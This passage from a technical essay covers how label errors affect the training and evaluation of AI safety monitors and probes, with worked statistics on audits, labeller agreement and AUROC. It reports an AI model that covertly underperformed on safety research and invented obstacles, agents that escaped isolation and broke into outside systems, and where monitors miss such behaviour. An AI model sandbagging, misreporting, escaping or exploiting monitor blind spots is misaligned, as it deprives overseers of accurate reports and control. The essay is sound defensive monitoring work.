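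The 2026 paper describes a method that checks its own assumptions and either rejects the data or returns a halfspace with a certificate that the halfspace's error is close to the best possible. The method finds a candidate halfspace, then cuts the data into thin slices by score. It checks that each slice contains the share of examples that a Gaussian would put there and that the averages within the slice look Gaussian. It also checks for regions where the recorded labels contradict the candidate more often than Massart noise allows. If the data is Gaussian with Massart noise, the method accepts it with high probability.

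For a safety probe, such a method would often reject the data, because two well-separated classes don't look like one Gaussian. The certificate also applies to the recorded labels, which may not match the developer's intended definition.

### A classifier that never flags

All these theorems bound total error. A monitor needs high recall at a low false-positive rate, and when the behaviour is rare, a low total error guarantees neither.

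Suppose 1% of texts are harmful, each text's label has at most a 5% chance of being flipped, and the average chance is 1%. A classifier that never flags anything is counted wrong only on texts labelled "harmful". These include nearly all of the harmful texts, which make up 1% of the total, and the harmless texts that were mislabelled, which make up about another 1%. The classifier's error is therefore about 2%, which is within the guarantee of 5% even though its recall is zero.

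Each harmful text that the classifier misses adds at least 0.9 errors, on average, to its excess over the best possible classifier, because the text's label is wrong at most 5% of the time. Guaranteeing a recall of 90% therefore requires an error rate within 0.09 percentage points of the best possible, which would also keep the false-positive rate to about 0.1%. This takes about 35 million labels, up to a constant, by the formula for unlimited computing time, but the hardness results suggest that no efficient method can guarantee such a small excess for every distribution.

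Giving the two recorded classes equal total weight does not make the theorem useful here. In the example, recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives by about 50 to 1, so each recorded positive would count about 50 times as much. A harmless text with a 5% chance of a "harmful" label would then behave like one with a 72% chance. Any harmless text with a flip probability above about 2% would break the Massart condition after this reweighting.

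Developers can instead write a training set in which half of the texts are truly harmful. A classifier that never flags anything is then wrong on half of the texts, so the guarantee excludes it. But with the same bound and average flip rate, an error of 5% on recorded labels still allows the classifier to misclassify 4.4% of texts. If all of those are harmless, its false-positive rate is 8.9%.

### Assumptions that a monitor breaks

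Training on a balanced set also breaks the assumption that new texts come from the same distribution as the training set. Even if the share of positives stayed the same, the assumption would fail because users change topics and attackers look for texts the monitor handles badly. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) partly avoids this assumption by extending the PQ learning framework to Massart noise. In this framework, training and test data can differ, but the classifier may decline to judge some examples. A monitor could send those to a reviewer, whose workload would depend on how many there are.

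The Massart results also assume that some halfspace separates the true classes perfectly. If the best boundary puts a correctly labelled text on the wrong side, that text counts as one whose label is always wrong, which violates the assumption that the probability of a wrong label is bounded below one half. Chen and colleagues relax the perfect-separation assumption by letting the probability of a positive label rise gradually with the score. They also allow limited deviations from this pattern, but then the output is no longer a single halfspace. The agnostic results don't require a perfect boundary, but they compare the probe only with the best halfspace, which may be a poor monitor.

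A developer also has to know the bound $r$, because the guarantee weakens if they set it too high and no longer applies if they set it too low. Checking 1,000 random labels can estimate the average flip rate, but the sample will contain about one example of a kind of text that makes up 0.1% of the data. The labeller could be wrong about every such text without the developer noticing.

When a single judge supplies the labels, the flip probability may have no bound below one half. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same text has a flip probability of either 0 or 1. Its errors look like Massart noise only if the activations don't clearly reflect their cause. Chen and colleagues describe a better fit for Massart noise, in which an agency distributes texts at random among many labellers, a minority of whom are untrustworthy. If most labellers would get each text right, random assignment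 keeps every flip probability below one half. Using several judges doesn't achieve this if they share a misconception.

### What happens to logistic regression

Work on safety probes rarely uses methods with Massart guarantees. Chen and colleagues compared Filtertron with logistic regression on two kinds of data, neither of which came from a language model.

The first dataset was artificial and had two features, only one of which determined the true label. Labels flipped only when the other feature was above 0.3. Logistic regression did significantly worse than Filtertron on this data, because the uneven errors had created a misleading association between the labels and the irrelevant feature. The two methods performed comparably when all labels flipped at the same rate, especially when that rate was high.

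The second was census data on 48,842 people, used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Chen and colleagues chose a target group, such as African Americans, left its labels unchanged, and flipped up to 40% of the labels for everyone else. Total accuracy was very similar for all methods, but Filtertron found noticeably more of the high earners in the target group than logistic regression did.

The census percentages show how a group with correct labels can end up worse off. About 12.5% of the African Americans in the data are high earners, compared with 25% of everyone else. Flipping 40% of everyone else's labels raises their recorded share of high earners to 45%, because most of them are low earners. Being African American then looks like much stronger evidence of a low income than it is. Removing race from the data didn't solve the problem for logistic regression, presumably because other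 fields partly reveal race.

A monitor could fail in the same way. If a judge wrongly labels many harmless English prompts as harmful but makes no mistakes in Finnish, a probe could learn to treat Finnish as a sign of harmlessness. It would then miss attacks in Finnish even though every Finnish label was correct. Overall accuracy could hide this, as it did in the census experiment, so a developer should measure recall separately for each language.

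### Which errors more data can overcome

None of the guarantees ensures that a probe learns the intended concept rather than a labeller's consistent misreading of it. Suppose a labeller marks every text with sensitive vocabulary as harmful and every other text as harmless. If the activations represent vocabulary clearly, a halfspace fits all the recorded labels. A perfect labeller asked to detect sensitive vocabulary would produce the same data, so no learning method can distinguish the two cases using only the recorded labels, however many there are.

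The Massart bound excludes this case by assumption, but it holds for the earlier labeller who wrongly marks 40% of harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary. Enough data can then reveal the true boundary, although under the formula for unlimited computing time this takes up to 25 times as many examples as with correct labels. If the labeller wrongly marks 60% of those texts, the bound fails, and more labels from the same source don't help.

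When a developer knows only the share of labels that are wrong, collecting more data may not help a classifier detect rare positives. If 1% of texts are harmful and 1% of all labels are wrong, the wrong labels could be exactly those on the harmful texts. The training data would then contain no texts labelled harmful, and the classifier that fits it best would never flag anything. A developer who suspects this needs correct labels for at least some of the harmful texts.

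## How to measure the share of wrong labels

Correct labels for a small random sample also show how common errors are in the rest of the dataset. The developer draws texts at random, asks a reliable person to label them again, and counts the mismatches. To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, the developer has to check about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{m^2}$$

texts. If 5% of labels are wrong, 456 texts are enough for a margin of two percentage points, and this number barely depends on the size of the dataset. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. The formula is unreliable if the sample contains only a few errors. If it contains none, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 300 texts without a mismatch put the rate below 1%.

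The person checking should not see the recorded label, because it could sway their judgement. They will also make mistakes. If 5% of the recorded labels are wrong and the checker mislabels 2% of texts, independently of the recorded errors, the two sets of labels will differ on 6.8% of texts. Rechecking those texts removes most of the overestimate, but it misses the 0.1% of texts that both labellers got wrong, because their labels agree.

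### Separate samples for recorded positives and negatives

A developer learns little about a monitor's training data from one overall error rate if positives are rare. In the earlier example of a rare behaviour, 2,880 of 100,000 texts are labelled "harmful", and 69% of those labels are wrong. A random sample of 456 texts would contain about 13 texts labelled "harmful". The developer would learn that roughly 2% of all labels are wrong, but very little about the "harmful" labels, where nearly all the errors are.

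Drawing 456 texts from the recorded positives alone gives their contamination rate $a$ to within about four percentage points. The error rate among the recorded negatives is harder to measure. Only 100 of the 97,120 are wrong, so a sample of 456 has a more than 60% chance of containing no errors. If it contains none, the developer can conclude only that fewer than 0.65% of recorded negatives are wrong, which allows for more than 600 missed texts. Since the labeller caught 900 harmful texts, the miss rate, which is 10% in this example, could then be anywhere from zero to about 41% as far as the developer can tell.

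Once the developer has estimates of both contamination rates, the flip rates follow from the share $\tilde\pi$ of texts recorded as positive:

$$\pi=(1-a)\,\tilde\pi+b\,(1-\tilde\pi),\qquad r_0=\frac{a\,\tilde\pi}{1-\pi},\qquad r_1=\frac{b\,(1-\tilde\pi)}{\pi}.$$

To estimate the number of missed texts to within half of its true value, the developer would need to check about 15,000 recorded negatives. The developer can check fewer by sampling more heavily from the texts most likely to be mislabeled. Suppose the developer ranks the recorded negatives by a probe's score, and the top 2,000 contain 80 of the 100 missed texts. Checking 500 of those 2,000 should find about 20 errors, each of which counts as four in the estimate. The developer also checks 1,000 of the other 95,120 texts, where each error counts as about 95. The estimated total then has a standard error of 46, compared with 80 if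 all 1,500 texts were drawn at random from the recorded negatives.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring texts. The developer still can't skip them, because any errors that the probe shares with the labeller will be in this group.

### Cases that a monitor lets through

The same kind of sampling can show how much a deployed monitor misses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's AI agents. Activation probes form the first layer, a model reviews what they flag, and an investigative agent examines what that model finds suspicious.

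OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if this causes false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

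Because the 5% sample is random, each case found in it represents about 20. Suppose the probes flag 420 real cases of misbehaviour in a month, and the reviewer finds nine more in the random sample. The probes then missed about 180 cases, and their recall is about 70%. Nine is a small number, so the 95% range runs from about 80 to 340 missed cases, which puts recall between 55% and 84%. Even if the reviewer found none, the probes could have missed nearly 60.

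This estimate would not cover OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement-learning runs or the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, because both skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer.

OpenAI also replayed the July attack in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that in the replay, the current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and notes that the test has no published independent validation. A replay shows whether the monitors would catch a known incident, while a random sample can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

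The estimate from the random sample still depends on the reviewer recognising misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI report on a model that abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of these sessions. If the reviewer misses the same kinds of misbehaviour as the probes, it will label such sessions harmless, and the estimate of missed cases will be too low. Having people label part of the 5% sample would test for this.

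### Agreement between labellers

Often nobody has trusted labels, but two or more labellers have worked on the same texts. The simplest statistic is the share of texts on which they agree, $p_o$. It can be high by chance. Two people who each label 95% of texts "harmless" at random will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement that would result if each labeller kept their own share of positive labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

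Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used GPT-5-mini to judge whether a model had complied with harmful requests. GPT-5-mini scored each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted responses scoring above 50 as harmful. To test these labels, they drew 250 responses labelled harmful and 250 labelled clean, and a person independently labelled all 500. The person's labels matched GPT-5-mini's for 90.6% of the responses.

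The judge's labels are split evenly, so chance agreement is 0.5 whatever share of the responses the person calls harmful. Kappa is therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{0.906-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.81,$$

which the researchers describe as strong agreement.

The same judge would get a much lower kappa on data where harmful responses are rare. Suppose it agrees with the person on 90.6% of the responses the person calls harmful and on 90.6% of the others. If only 5% of responses are harmful, the two still agree on 90.6% of all responses, but chance agreement rises to 83% and kappa falls to 0.45. A developer therefore can't use kappa to tell which of two judges is better if they were tested on datasets with different shares of harmful responses.

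Xiao and Aranguri do not say how many of the 47 disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses, and the split greatly affects the estimated share of harmful responses. In their main test, the judge called 7.6% of responses harmful. If the audited responses were typical of that test and all 47 disagreements were false alarms, 6.2% of responses would be harmful by the person's standard. If all 47 were misses, 25% would be, because the judge calls most responses clean. Kappa is 0.81 in both cases.

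Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of labellers, including datasets where different people labelled different texts:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the share of mismatched pairs among labels for the same text, with each text weighted by its number of labels. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the share of mismatched pairs when labels are paired at random across the whole dataset. For the 500 responses, $D_o$ is 0.094 and $D_e$ is about 0.5, so alpha is also 0.81. Alpha also has versions for ordered labels, which count a mismatch between 1 and 10 as worse than one between 5 and 6.

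None of these statistics measures accuracy. With two possible labels, two labellers disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If $c$ is the share of texts that both get wrong, then

$$\text{average error rate}=\frac{1-p_o}{2}+c .$$

For 90.6% agreement, the first term, half the disagreement rate, is 4.7%. The second term, $c$, is the share of texts that both labellers get wrong, and it can't be estimated from the agreement rate alone. If the two labellers err independently and equally often, $c$ is about 0.2% and each is wrong on about 5% of texts. If they also share a misconception that affects another tenth of the texts, their average error rate is about 15%, and kappa may be just as high.

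### Estimating each labeller's error rates

With three or more labellers, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is without any trusted labels. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. For two classes, it works as follows:

1. For each text $i$, start with a probability $p_i$ of being positive equal to the share of labellers who marked it positive.
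2. Treat these probabilities as if they were the truth. The average of the $p_i$ estimates the share of positives, $\pi$. Each labeller's flip rates come from comparing that labeller's labels with the $p_i$. For example, labeller $j$'s miss rate $r_{1j}$ is the sum of $p_i$ over the texts that $j$ marked negative, divided by the sum over all the texts $j$ labelled.
3. Recalculate each $p_i$ with Bayes' rule, giving more weight to labellers with low flip rates:

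$$\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\prod_{j\,\text{says positive}}\frac{1-r_{1j}}{r_{0j}}\;\prod_{j\,\text{says negative}}\frac{r_{1j}}{1-r_{0j}} .$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 10% of texts are harmful. Two careful labellers each flag 5% of harmless texts and miss 10% of harmful ones, while a careless third makes each error 30% of the time. If one careful labeller and the careless one mark a text as harmful and the other careful labeller marks it as harmless, a majority vote would label it harmful. The formula gives odds of $\frac19\times18\times0.105\times2.33\approx0.49$ that the text is harmful, or a probability of 33%.

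Estimating flip rates from the labels alone requires at least three labellers. Three labellers can produce eight patterns of labels, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns: the share of positives and two flip rates for each labeller. Two labellers give only three numbers for five unknowns. The developer must also assume that the labellers are mostly right, because the data would fit equally well with the two classes swapped.

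The calculation multiplies the labellers' evidence together, which is correct only if their errors are independent within each true class. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts are harmful and another 200 are harmless homework about pathogens. Three judges all mistake the homework for harmful requests and otherwise mislabel 2% of texts, independently of each other. A fourth labeller, a human expert, does not share this misconception and mislabels 5%.

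The algorithm then groups the harmful texts and the homework into one class of 400 "positives". It estimates that each judge flags only 2% of negatives, when the correct figure is 26%, and that the expert misses half of all positives, because she labels nearly all the homework harmless. More texts would not correct these estimates, because the four labellers' remaining errors are independent within each of the algorithm's two classes, so the model fits the data perfectly.

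Judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures. These figures come from leaderboard questions rather than safety labels, but they are a good reason not to assume that judges from different companies make independent errors. A developer who uses several judges should have a person check some of the texts on which the judges are unanimous, because the algorithm treats those labels as correct.

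### Finding errors with the probe's own predictions

Many training sets have only one label per text. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed in *Confident Learning* (2021), compares that label with the predictions of a trained classifier. It applies to a probe with two classes as follows:

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train the probe on the others and record its predicted probabilities for the texts it did not see.
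2. Calculate two thresholds. The threshold for "positive" is the average predicted probability of a positive label among recorded positives, and the threshold for "negative" is the average predicted probability of a negative label among recorded negatives.
3. Assign each text to a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches both, choose the class with the higher probability. If it reaches neither, leave the text out.
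4. Count how often the assigned class differs from the recorded label, separately for recorded positives and recorded negatives. Scale the counts up to include the texts left out.

For example, suppose 1,000 texts are labeled "positive". The method assigns 600 of them to the positive class and 200 to the negative class, and leaves out the rest. The estimate of $a$ is 200/800, or 25%, which means about 250 wrong labels. Another 9,000 texts are labeled "negative". The method assigns 8,019 of them to the negative class and 81 to the positive class, so $b$ is about 1%, which means about 90 wrong labels. The dataset has about 840 true positives (750 + 90), and the flip rates are 2.7% for true negatives and 10.7% for true positives.

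The first step is essential for probes because a probe with more weights than examples can reproduce all of its training labels, including the wrong ones, so its predictions on those examples would not reveal the errors. Unlike a fixed cutoff, the thresholds in the second step account for how random label flips compress the probabilities.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the counts are right if the errors are random and the predictions are close to ideal, which roughly means that the predicted probability depends only on the true class. Real probes give borderline texts intermediate probabilities, and an ambiguous text on the wrong side of the boundary can look like a labelling error. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a low probability for the recorded label as a heuristic sign that the label is wrong. To list suspect labels, the developer sorts the texts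 by this probability, lowest first, and takes as many from the top as the estimated number of errors.

### Flip rates and texts whose class is certain

A developer who knows the true class of some texts can estimate the flip rates more simply. As shown earlier, if a text's true probability of being positive is $\eta(x)$, random flips make its probability of being labelled positive $\tilde\eta(x)=r_0+(1-r_0-r_1)\,\eta(x)$. That probability is $r_0$ for a text that is certainly harmless and $1-r_1$ for one that is certainly harmful. Researchers call such texts anchor points. If a labeller marks eight of 400 plainly harmless recipes as harmful, the estimate of $r_0$ is 2%, with a 95% range of about 0.9% to 3.9%.

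Even if the developer can't name any anchor points, it may be enough to assume that some exist, as Menon and colleagues did in 2015. The lowest value of $\tilde\eta$ then equals $r_0$, and the highest equals $1-r_1$. In a finite sample, the highest of thousands of estimated probabilities is usually too high, because taking the maximum favors texts whose estimates chance has pushed up. Using a high percentile instead reduces this error. Goswami and colleagues note that the number of anchor points needed grows with the number of classes, but a monitor usually has only two.

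Without an assumption of this kind, a single set of labels can't determine the flip rates, however large the set is. Suppose the developer knows $\tilde\eta$ exactly and finds that it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The table gives three explanations for this range.

| Flip rates $r_0$ and $r_1$ | True probability of being positive | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 0.2 to 0.8 | no errors, but every text is ambiguous |
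| 10% and 10% | 0.125 to 0.875 | some errors and some ambiguity |
| 20% and 20% | 0 to 1 | more errors, and some texts are clear-cut |

For each row, solving the equation for $\eta(x)$ gives a valid probability for every text. All three rows therefore produce the same joint distribution of activations and recorded labels, so no algorithm can tell them apart. The argument works for any $r_0$ up to the lowest value of $\tilde\eta$ and any $r_1$ up to one minus its highest value. The labels give only upper limits on the flip rates, and assuming that anchor points exist amounts to setting the flip rates equal to those limits.

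The limits hold only if labelling errors are random. Labellers presumably make fewer mistakes on clear-cut texts than on difficult ones, so an error rate measured on plainly harmless recipes is probably lower than the rate for questions about toxicology. A random audit avoids this problem because it includes difficult texts in proportion to how common they are.

### Comparing error detectors

SimiFeat, one of the methods that Goswami and colleagues describe, instead assumes that texts with similar activations usually have the same true label. It uses the labels of each example's nearest neighbours to judge whether the example's own label is wrong. This resembles Dawid and Skene's method, with the neighbours acting as extra labellers, and it fails for the same reason if neighbouring texts share an error. It can also mistake correct labels for errors when a small change in wording reverses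 the true label, as with the XSTest questions about killing a process and killing a person.

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues searched for wrong labels in 11 datasets for training harmless language models. The datasets come from collections such as Jigsaw's Civil Comments and Anthropic's red-teaming conversations. The researchers found and corrected errors in 6.16% of the labels on average. Goswami and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 3.3% for ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. The two figures are not directly comparable because they depend on how the researchers searched and what they counted as an error.

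Goswami and colleagues built AQuA to compare label-error detectors under the same conditions. Earlier studies had used more than 40 datasets and 47 kinds of classifier, which made their results hard to compare. AQuA has 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series. They added known errors to the labels, ran a detector, removed the examples it flagged and trained a new classifier on the rest. In total, they ran more than 1,000 experiments with four detectors.

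Besides confident learning and SimiFeat, the detectors included Area Under the Margin, which measures throughout training how far the score for an example's recorded label exceeds the highest score for any other label. If the recorded label is wrong, similar examples with correct labels keep pushing the scores toward the correct label, so this margin stays low. The fourth detector, CINCER, asks an expert about each suspicious example and explains the suspicion by showing a training example that contradicts it.

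AQuA has limited relevance to safety probes because only two of its datasets are text (film reviews and hate speech on Twitter) and its classifiers are complete networks rather than linear probes. A developer can run a similar test on a probe's own training data by flipping 200 labels at random and counting how many a detector finds. This count overstates how well the detector finds real labeling mistakes, because random flips often land on easy texts, where the wrong label stands out, while a judge's mistakes tend to fall on texts that look like the wrong class.

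### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

Probes have helped find wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often disagreed with CoLA's labels. They read sentences that the feature marked as ungrammatical but CoLA labelled as grammatical, and many did look ungrammatical. They later found that ordinary logistic regression identified such errors too.

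One study estimated how common wrong labels are in CoLA by asking GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 random sentences from it. The models' majority vote contradicted CoLA's label for 25% of them. The CoLA paper reports a similar check with native English speakers, in which the disagreement rate was 13%.

At most one of these figures can be the true error rate. If the native speakers' 13% is correct for these 1,000 sentences, the three models' vote must be wrong on at least 12% of them to disagree with the labels on 25%. If the vote is correct, the native speakers missed many errors. The models may all misjudge grammar in the same way, which voting would not correct. The 25% therefore measures how often two imperfect sources disagree. A linguist could resolve the conflict by checking a random sample of the disputed sentences.

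Kantamneni and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the original labels: ordinary logistic regression, a probe on 128 autoencoder features, and a probe on only the single feature. They tested the classifiers on new sentences, using the models' vote as the correct answer. All three had about the same accuracy overall, and so did CoLA's own labels. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the single feature did best and logistic regression did considerably worse than the other two.

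This doesn't make the single feature better at judging grammar. With only two possible answers, agreeing with the vote on a disputed sentence means contradicting CoLA's label, so a classifier that predicts the labels poorly will tend to agree with the vote more often on these sentences. Since overall accuracy was about the same, the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. The result for logistic regression is more informative. It was not trained on the test sentences, so it could not have memorised their labels. If it agrees with CoLA's label on a disputed sentence, it has probably learned some of the pattern behind the disputed labels, which suggests that they are not just random errors.

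### Errors that a probe has learned

A probe reveals a wrong label only if it predicts a different one. It usually does when the errors are random, because they follow no pattern that it could learn. When the errors are systematic, whether the probe disagrees with the label depends on how often the labeller makes the mistake.

In the earlier vocabulary example, a labeller marks 40% of the harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary as harmful, and logistic regression learns that frequency. It then assigns the wrong labels on these texts a probability of 40% and the correct ones 60%, so sorting the labels from least to most probable puts the wrong ones first. If the labeller instead marks 60% of these texts as harmful, the correct labels get the lower probability, and a developer who deletes the least probable labels will make the dataset worse.

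Confident learning does no better at estimating the total. In the 60% case, its thresholds are about 0.91 for "positive" and 0.83 for "negative". Harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary have probabilities of 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative", both below the thresholds, so the method leaves them all out and gives an error estimate of zero, although 15% of the labels are wrong. If the labeller marks every such text as harmful, the probe agrees with all the labels and no label is flagged, although a quarter of them are wrong.

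To find such errors, a developer needs evidence independent of the labels. Xiao and Aranguri had this kind of evidence for the data used to train OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each prompt in that data, GPT-4o had graded responses from different models, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response. The researchers noticed that the trained model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. They collected 150 prompts that triggered this behaviour and averaged the difference in activations between harmful and harmless responses.

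All 378,341 training pairs were ranked by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses pointed in the same direction. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining the model reduced the share of harmful responses from 7.6% to 2.9%. Removing 30,000 random pairs reduced it only to 6.7%.

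GPT-4o's grades determined which response in each training pair was preferred. The researchers calculated the direction for the ranking using GPT-5-mini's judgments of which responses were harmful, so the ranking could expose errors in GPT-4o's grades, but it could have missed errors that both models make. The experiment also does not show how many of the 30,000 pairs had wrong labels. To estimate that number, someone would have to read a random sample of the pairs.

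## How wrong test labels distort a monitor's measured quality

A wrong label in a test set can make a monitor's correct decision look like a mistake, or a mistake look correct. If the errors are random, each recorded class is a simple mixture of truly positive and truly negative examples, so a developer who knows the contamination rates $a$ and $b$ can calculate the effect.

### AUROC moves towards one half

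AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen recorded positive scores higher than a randomly chosen recorded negative, with ties counted as half. Either label in a pair can be right or wrong, so label errors produce four kinds of pair. Let $A$ be the true AUROC.

| Recorded positive is truly | Recorded negative is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the recorded positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
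| positive | negative | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| positive | positive | $(1-a)\,b$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| negative | negative | $a\,(1-b)$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| negative | positive | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the measured AUROC:

$$\tilde A=(1-a-b)\,A+\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde A-\tfrac12=(1-a-b)\big(A-\tfrac12\big).$$

Menon and colleagues proved in 2015 that random label errors shrink a monitor's measured lead over chance by the same factor as they shrink the difference between the class means.

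In the earlier example of 100,000 texts, 69% of recorded positives and 0.1% of recorded negatives are wrong, so the factor is 0.31. A monitor with a true AUROC of 0.98 has a measured AUROC of about 0.65, and a perfect monitor reaches only 0.66. A developer could easily discard either monitor, even though only about 2% of all labels are wrong.

Dividing the measured lead by 0.31 recovers the true AUROC in principle, but also magnifies uncertainty. If $a$ is known only to within four percentage points, as in the earlier audit of 456 recorded positives, a measured AUROC of 0.65 could correspond to a true value of 0.92 or to 1.06, which is impossible because AUROC can't exceed 1.

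Even with perfect labels, a monitor may be unable to reach an AUROC of 1 because some texts are ambiguous. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best achievable AUROC from corrupted labels, such as the average of $m$ noisy labels for each of $n$ texts. The estimation error is of order $m^{-1/2}+n^{-1/3}$. Halving the first term takes four times as many labels per text, and halving the second takes eight times as many texts. The method assumes that, apart from noise, the average label depends only on the text's true probability of being positive. A labeller who overreacts to particular words breaks this assumption.

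### The false-positive floor

Let $F$ be the true false-positive rate and $R$ the true recall. Random errors turn them into

$$\tilde F=(1-b)\,F+b\,R,\qquad \tilde R=(1-a)\,R+a\,F.$$

Errors among the recorded positives lower the measured recall roughly in proportion. If 10% of the recorded positives are truly negative, a perfect monitor has a measured recall of 90%. Errors among the recorded negatives can do much more harm. If 0.5% of the recorded negatives are truly positive, a perfect monitor flags exactly those texts, so its measured false-positive rate is 0.5%. These errors barely change its measured AUROC, which is 0.9975.

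Suppose the developer sets the threshold to get a measured false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 50 of the 10,000 recorded negatives are positives mislabeled as negatives. The monitor can flag only ten of the 10,000, so it must miss at least 40 of the 50 mislabeled positives. If the labeling errors are random, these positives are like any others, so the monitor also misses at least 80% of positives in general. When a fraction $b$ of recorded negatives are actually positive, a measured rate of $f$ below $b$ limits recall to $f/b$.

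When label errors are systematic, the monitor loses recall on texts that resemble the positives mislabeled as negative. If a judge labels harmful requests in cipher as harmless, the threshold has to rise above most of those requests' scores. Recall on harmful requests in plain English can stay high if they score even higher.

A developer can create the same floor by treating unlabelled live traffic as harmless. Menon and colleagues include this as a special case where $a$ is zero and $b$ is the share of harmful exchanges in the traffic. If 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, the floor is 0.01%, the rate that made a monitor workable in the first section's example. A threshold that flags 0.005% of that traffic can catch at most half of the harmful exchanges.

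Label errors also distort a threshold chosen to minimise a weighted sum of error rates. Kramár and colleagues use such a sum, in which a false alarm counts ten times as much as a missed attack. With the labels in the 100,000-text example, minimising it would give the threshold that is best when a false alarm counts about 31 times as much as a missed attack, so the monitor would flag too few texts. Menon and colleagues prove that only a sum with equal weights keeps the same optimum whatever the contamination rates are.

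Solving the two equations for the true false-positive rate gives

$$F=\frac{(1-a)\,\tilde F-b\,\tilde R}{1-a-b}.$$

When the false-positive rate is low, a small error in $b$, the share of recorded negatives that are actually positive, can change the result of this correction a lot. Suppose all recorded positives are correct, the measured recall is 90% and the measured false-positive rate is 0.5%. The true false-positive rate is 0.14% if $b$ is 0.4% and 0.05% if $b$ is 0.5%, while at 0.6% the formula gives a negative number. Estimating $b$ to within 0.1 percentage points would require checking about 19,000 labels. Reading only the recorded negatives that the monitor flags is much less work, because a test with 10,000 recorded negatives would have only 50 of these.

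But reading only those texts favours the monitor, because it removes errors that count against the monitor and leaves in place harmful texts that both the labeller and the monitor missed. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) checked disagreements in both directions when they tested monitors for sabotage by AI agents. A judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, had labelled each step of an agent's work as pursuing a hidden side task or not. The researchers sampled 120 cases that a text monitor had flagged and the judge had labelled benign, and two further rounds of judging found no side-task work in any of them. They also sampled 87 cases that the judge had labelled as side-task work and the monitor had not flagged. One of the new rounds upheld 97.7% of these labels, but it again used Haiku, this time with access to the agent's reasoning, so an error that Haiku makes consistently could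 have gone undetected.

### High AUROC with low recall

Recall can be much lower than AUROC even without label errors. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as a broken tool or an order from a supposed authority. A judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each agent's report to the user with the record of the agent's actions. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained logistic-regression probes on its activations. A transcript's score is the highest score of any token the agent wrote.

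The test set for explicit false claims had 37 positive and 295 negative transcripts, and the probe's AUROC on it was 0.979. The probe caught 18.9% of the positives (seven of 37) when the threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. With so few positives, the 18.9% estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 10% to 34%.

These false-positive rates also make the probe look more usable than it is, because Zhang and colleagues measured recall per transcript but false positives per turn. The benchmark's transcripts average 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, about 15% of honest 16-turn transcripts would contain at least one.

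Zhang and colleagues do not attribute the gap between AUROC and recall to label errors. Such a gap can occur even with correct labels if a small share of honest turns score higher than most lies. Wrong labels could have contributed, though. If the negative transcripts also averaged 16 turns, they contained about 4,700 turns, and 47 mislabelled turns with high scores would be enough to reach the 1% false-positive limit.

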